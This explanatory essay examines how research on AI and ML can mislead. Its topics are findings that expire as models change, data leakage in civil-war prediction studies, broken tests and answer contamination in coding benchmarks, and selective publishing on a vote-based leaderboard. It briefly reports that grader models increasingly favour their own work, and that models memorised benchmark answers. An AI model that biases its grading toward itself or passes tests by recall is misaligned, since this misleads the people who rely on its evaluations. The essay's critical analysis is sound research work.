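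Hong and colleagues give several reasons why models' benchmark scores don't match their performance on real work. Benchmark designers often want to distinguish new models from old ones rather than compare models with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for the benchmark. These problems don't make the index wrong as a summary of benchmark results, but they make it risky to conclude that models that tie on it would be equally useful at work.

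### Findings that expire

Another problem for research on language models is that the models keep changing. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they ran the same test on every model and fitted a trend line showing how the effect changed with newer releases. They called a finding expired if the trend had fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect by September 2026.

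In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, the models rarely invented citations, although some still did.

They classed 22 of the 50 findings (44%) as expired, 17 (34%) as weakened, 8 (16%) as persisting and 3 (6%) as strengthened. Most findings had expired or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication.

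The 44% and SCORE's failures measure different things. People have probably not changed much in ten years, so when a psychology experiment fails to replicate, the failure casts some doubt on the original result. The 2023 finding about citations may have been entirely correct for the version of ChatGPT that the researchers tested. Recent models differ from that version, and their developers were trying to improve on it.

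Many of the expired findings were about weaknesses, such as miscounting letters, making arithmetic mistakes, overlooking facts in the middle of long documents, and abandoning correct answers when a user objected. Anyone still relying on those findings would underestimate current models. Social biases and vulnerability to malicious instructions had weakened but not disappeared, and models that grade other models' work had become more likely to favour their own. Because the verdicts come from trend lines, an expired weakness can still be strong in individual models.

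A finding about language models therefore needs a date and a model name. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) uses the term "claim currency" for how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after the models or the systems around them have changed. A capability ranking can go out of date with the next release, while a finding about how much students trust AI may last much longer. One paper in the study's sample was published three days after acceptance, but the newest model it tested was already about 287 days old.

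Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes an April 2026 paper that reported that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain biology questions. The study tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner does not fault its design, and the paper acknowledges the limitation, but its broader claim was out of date when it appeared. He suggests publishing such results before peer review, or perhaps without it. This would help results appear before they are out of date, but it would also remove a chance to catch mistakes unrelated to the model's age.

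### Working out why a result changed

When a result is tested again, it is easier to show that it has changed than to explain why. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* gives the example of a 2009 political experiment that used President Obama in its materials. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on whether the original claim was about Obama, sitting presidents or leaders in general. If the result changes, critics can reasonably dispute whether the new experiment tested the same claim.

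A successful replication can also mislead, because both studies may share a flaw. Varying the suspected cause is more informative, as Doyen and colleagues did with the experimenters' expectations. The three versions of the ImageNet test are similarly useful because the models stayed the same and only the choice of photographs changed.

With language models, a researcher can retest a result by running the old model alongside the new one on the same prompts. If only the old model shows the effect, the models have changed. If neither does, the original result may have depended on luck or on some detail of the setup. But old models often become unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) checked the 15 models named in one study and found that ten could no longer be queried by August 2026. A few, such as Google's Gemma 3, have publicly available weights, so a researcher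 with suitable hardware could still run them. Researchers can't do this with a commercial model if its developer has withdrawn it and kept the weights private.

Even a side-by-side test would not show why a model improved. Its developer may have made it better at a whole class of problems or trained it on the well-known examples that critics kept using. Early language models were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". A model that now gets it right may have learned to count letters or just learned the answer for that word, and a researcher can only find out by asking about other words.

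## What audits of published results have found

An audit checks the data and code behind a published result for errors. It can explain why a result is wrong, whereas a failed retest often shows only that the result didn't hold up a second time. But auditors can only examine what the researchers shared, and an analysis without errors may still fail on new data.

### Leakage in civil-war prediction

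Political scientists have long used logistic regression to study why civil wars start. The model gives each predictor, such as a country's wealth, a single weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability of war. Recently, several papers claimed that complex models such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, predict civil war far better.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, started with 124 papers and audited the 12 that predicted civil war, used a train-test split and shared their complete code and data. Four had errors, and these were the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. If the four papers with errors had been a random draw from the 12, the chance of getting those four would have been 1 in 495. The errors most likely created the advantage, although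 auditors may also look harder at a surprising claim.

All the errors were forms of leakage, in which a model gets information in training or testing that it would not have in real use. Three of the papers mishandled missing values, which researchers often fill in by imputation, estimating them from the rest of the dataset. Muchlinski and colleagues imputed the training and test data together. Colaresi and Mahmood, and separately Wang, incorrectly reused an imputed dataset.

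A simplified example shows how this can inflate a score. Suppose economic growth averages −2% in years when a war starts and 3% in other years, and the software fills every gap with the average for that kind of year, even in the test data. A test case with a gap then contains its own answer, because a growth figure of exactly −2% almost always means war. A decision tree can learn a rule about that exact figure, but logistic regression benefits less because it can only give growth a single weight. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly found that leakage affected both kinds of model but that the complex ones picked up false patterns more easily. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the data first and working out how to fill the gaps from the training cases alone, without using the test cases' outcomes.

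The fourth paper, by Kaufman and colleagues, used proxies for the outcome as predictors. Kapoor and Narayanan give a clearer example from medicine, where a study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. Such a model will score well but can't help undiagnosed patients.

The two researchers also keep a running list of cases of leakage on a Princeton University web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. Its civil-war entry includes training on data from after the period being predicted. If a country's records for 1991 and 1993 are in the training data and its 1992 record is in the test data, the model can use what happened in 1993 to "predict" 1992.

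Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and compared the models again by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case of war than to a randomly chosen case of peace. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In three of the papers, the complex models no longer did better than logistic regression. In Wang's paper, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The logistic regressions performed this well even though political scientists had designed them to explain past wars rather than predict new ones.

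Besides leakage, another weakness was that nine of the 12 papers compared models without a significance test or any other measure of uncertainty. One of them, by Blair and Sambanis, had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data. It reported an AUC of 0.85 for its preferred model, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95, and the model's lead over four alternatives was not significant.

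### Types and counts of leakage

From reviews in many fields, Kapoor and Narayanan drew up eight types of leakage.

| Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score the model on the cases it learned from |
| Shared preparation | Researchers fill gaps or rebalance the data before splitting them |
| Shared choice of predictors | Researchers use the test cases to decide which predictors to include |
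| Duplicates | The same case appears in both the training and the test data |
| Illegitimate predictors | A predictor stands in for the outcome |
| Training on the future | The training data include events later than those in the test data |
| Related cases | Images from one patient appear in both sets, although the claim is about new patients |
| Unrepresentative test cases | Researchers leave out hard cases, such as borderline autism, but make claims about everyone |

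Researchers can easily make the mistake of choosing predictors before splitting their data. If they take 1,000 irrelevant measurements from 100 patients, about 50 will correlate significantly with the diagnosis by chance. If they pick those 50 and then split the patients into training and test groups, the correlations will partly hold in the test group too, because those patients helped produce them.

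Kapoor and Narayanan count unrepresentative test cases as leakage because the effect on the score is the same, though they acknowledge that this stretches the term's usual meaning. Their broader definition is reasonable for someone deciding whether to trust a score, but it also means that more papers count as affected.

The counts depend on such decisions. A draft of *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) listed 329 affected papers from 20 reviews, and the published version lists 294 from 22. The draft included all 62 papers from a radiology review and all 30 from a computer security review. The running list now includes 16 of the radiology papers and 22 of the security papers.

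At its latest update, in May 2024, the list covered 41 reviews in 30 fields and 648 affected papers. One review of research on predicting court decisions and other legal outcomes accounts for 156 of those papers, nearly a quarter.

The list gives the number of papers examined for only 20 of the 41 reviews. Those 20 reviews examined 1,014 papers and found leakage in 560, or 55%, with rates from 15% in one neuroimaging review to 100% in two small reviews. These figures don't give an error rate for science, because a review gets on the list only if it found leakage, and researchers are more likely to review a field when they already suspect a problem. Most reviewers also read only the papers, which biases the rate downward. None of the leakage in the civil-war studies was visible without the code and data.

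An affected paper may still be correct. On the Princeton University page, Kapoor and Narayanan say that the evidence may fall short of the accepted standard, or the claim may hold in fewer circumstances than stated. Narayanan adds that he has made such errors several times in his own work.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form, called a model info sheet, to prevent leakage. Researchers have to argue that they kept the training and test data apart, that every predictor is legitimate, and that the test cases represent the population in their claim. REFORMS, a broader 2024 checklist by 19 researchers including Kapoor, Narayanan and Hullman, has 32 questions that also cover the study's goals, data quality, the choice of measures and the limits of the findings.

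There is little evidence that such forms help. Kapoor and Narayanan tried the info sheets on the four civil-war papers and concluded that the sheets would have exposed every error, but they already knew what the errors were. The original researchers might have filled in the same sheets sincerely and still missed them. A better test would assign the checklist to some research teams at random and then audit every team's code.

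### Faulty tests and memorised answers

Companies usually support claims about a new AI model with scores on shared benchmarks, so an auditor has to check the benchmark too. SWE-bench, for example, measures whether a model can repair software. Each problem comes from a real request for a change to one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the request and the old code, and it solves the problem if its new code passes tests it can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

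By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, so it audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of the results of an audit. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a detail that was not in the request. One test required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional changes that nobody had asked the model to make. The remaining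 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. Auditing failures is a sensible way to find tests that reject correct work, but it tends to miss tests that accept incorrect work, because models pass those.

Faulty tests of this kind lower scores, while contamination, in which a model has seen the benchmark's problems or answers in training, raises them. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-problem benchmark. The tests for one problem required a setting called "edit_only" that the request did not call for. The model's written reasoning showed prior knowledge of the setting and of roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

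OpenAI then tested for contamination directly by having GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the request for at least some problems. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much in its questions. The results show that contamination occurred, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points it added to each model's score.

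A model that solves a problem without having seen the answer can fail a test that requires an unstated detail, while contamination helps models that have seen the answer. Together, these two problems can change which model comes first as well as the scores.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which it later audited too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. This time the faults included tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers identified this as the most common issue in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

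The best score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one. It could have passed them through lenient tests, lucky guesses or contamination, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

### Whether benchmarks measure what their names promise

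Even a benchmark with perfect tests may not measure the ability it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. The team searched the proceedings of six leading conferences by keyword and applied the same criteria to every paper, so its percentages describe a defined group of papers, which the leakage list does not.

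Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The share was slightly higher among the civil-war papers, at three of 12. Omitting a test matters mainly when the difference between the results is small.

Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity. Most (78.2%) defined the ability they were meant to measure, but the experts considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, has no agreed meaning, so two benchmarks for it could rank the same models differently. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

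The choice of questions can also limit what a score measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners will have chosen numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model handles awkward ones. The designers relied entirely on datasets that were easy to obtain in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and partly on such datasets in another 27.0%.

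Some of these judgements are subjective. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The share of papers with statistical tests is probably more reliable than the share with contested definitions, because reviewers can more easily see whether a paper contains a test than decide whether a definition is contested.

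### Publishing the best of many scores

An accurate benchmark can still mislead if companies choose which scores to publish. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, ranks models by public vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The operators, LMArena, then fit a score to each model so that, leaving ties aside:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

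A model with a 100-point lead over another should therefore win 64% of the votes between them, and one with an 11-point lead should win about 51.6%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from about two million of these contests. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and could then publish only the best. Meta had 27 private versions on the leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

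To see what a company could gain by submitting several versions of a model, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In simulations, testing more versions raised the best score further, but the researchers give the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

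In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulated gains depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. It puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and says that this gain shrinks towards zero as new users vote on the released model. It also attributes the difference between the two identical copies to ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlap.

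The last point doesn't really answer the criticism, because a company that picks the highest of several scores is exploiting noise. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points. By the best-of-many calculation, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 22 points too high on average. The operators' smaller figure is also plausible, since more votes mean less noise. A company's gain would have depended on how many votes each version had received when the company chose, and on how many new votes came in afterwards.

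LMArena also argues that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. This is fair if the voters' preferences match what other users need, but a version can also win by suiting those voters in particular. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with increasing shares of Arena data. The models' win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of 500 questions, so the gain might not carry over to the leaderboard.

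The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues say that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many versions, whereas LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could do so. LMArena did agree to mark a model's score as provisional if the company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. The label would stay until 2,000 new votes had come in after the release.

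This would correct much of the statistical bias, but the unpublished results would still be missing. The software developer Simon Willison objected on his blog that those scores would help people judge how well a company builds models in general. Without them, readers can't tell a company that produced one strong version out of 27 from one whose only attempt was just as strong, even if both published scores are accurate.

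### Proofs that outsiders can check

Some capability claims depend much less on trust in the company or the benchmark. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how waves focus. Roughly, the conjecture is that a wave can focus very sharply only for a brief time, so the focusing at a typical moment is much milder. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and the new proof covers every dimension.

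OpenAI announced the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Yang Liang (2026) reported in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, for the Chinese news site DoNews, that the company obtained the proof on 18 October and had a version in Lean the next day. It then put both online. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. Anyone can download the Lean file and run the check.

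This removes most of the errors described above. The models can't have memorised the answer, because nobody knew it. There is no sample of test questions that could be unrepresentative or badly labelled, and a proof remains valid even if it uses an unexpected name or method. Selection probably makes the best of 27 leaderboard scores too high, but a proof that a model finds on its 27th attempt is as sound as one it finds on its first.

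Lean can only check the formal statement it receives, so people still have to confirm that this statement means the same as the original problem. That can be easy. On 6 October, OpenAI released mathematical results that included one about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement of this result is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition from Lean's public library, which leaves little room for a mismatch.

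The same release shows why it matters whether a proof has been checked in Lean. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the 372 results had a complete Lean proof at the time. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. The company had warned, in notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of the results without Lean versions "could have issues".

A checked proof can show that a system solved a particular problem, but readers also need to know about the failures to judge how often it succeeds. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it is publishing statistics on the number of problems attempted. Leech and colleagues put that number at about 4,000, so the 372 results are about 9% of attempts. OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 to be full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6%. It had earlier reported a success rate of 45%.
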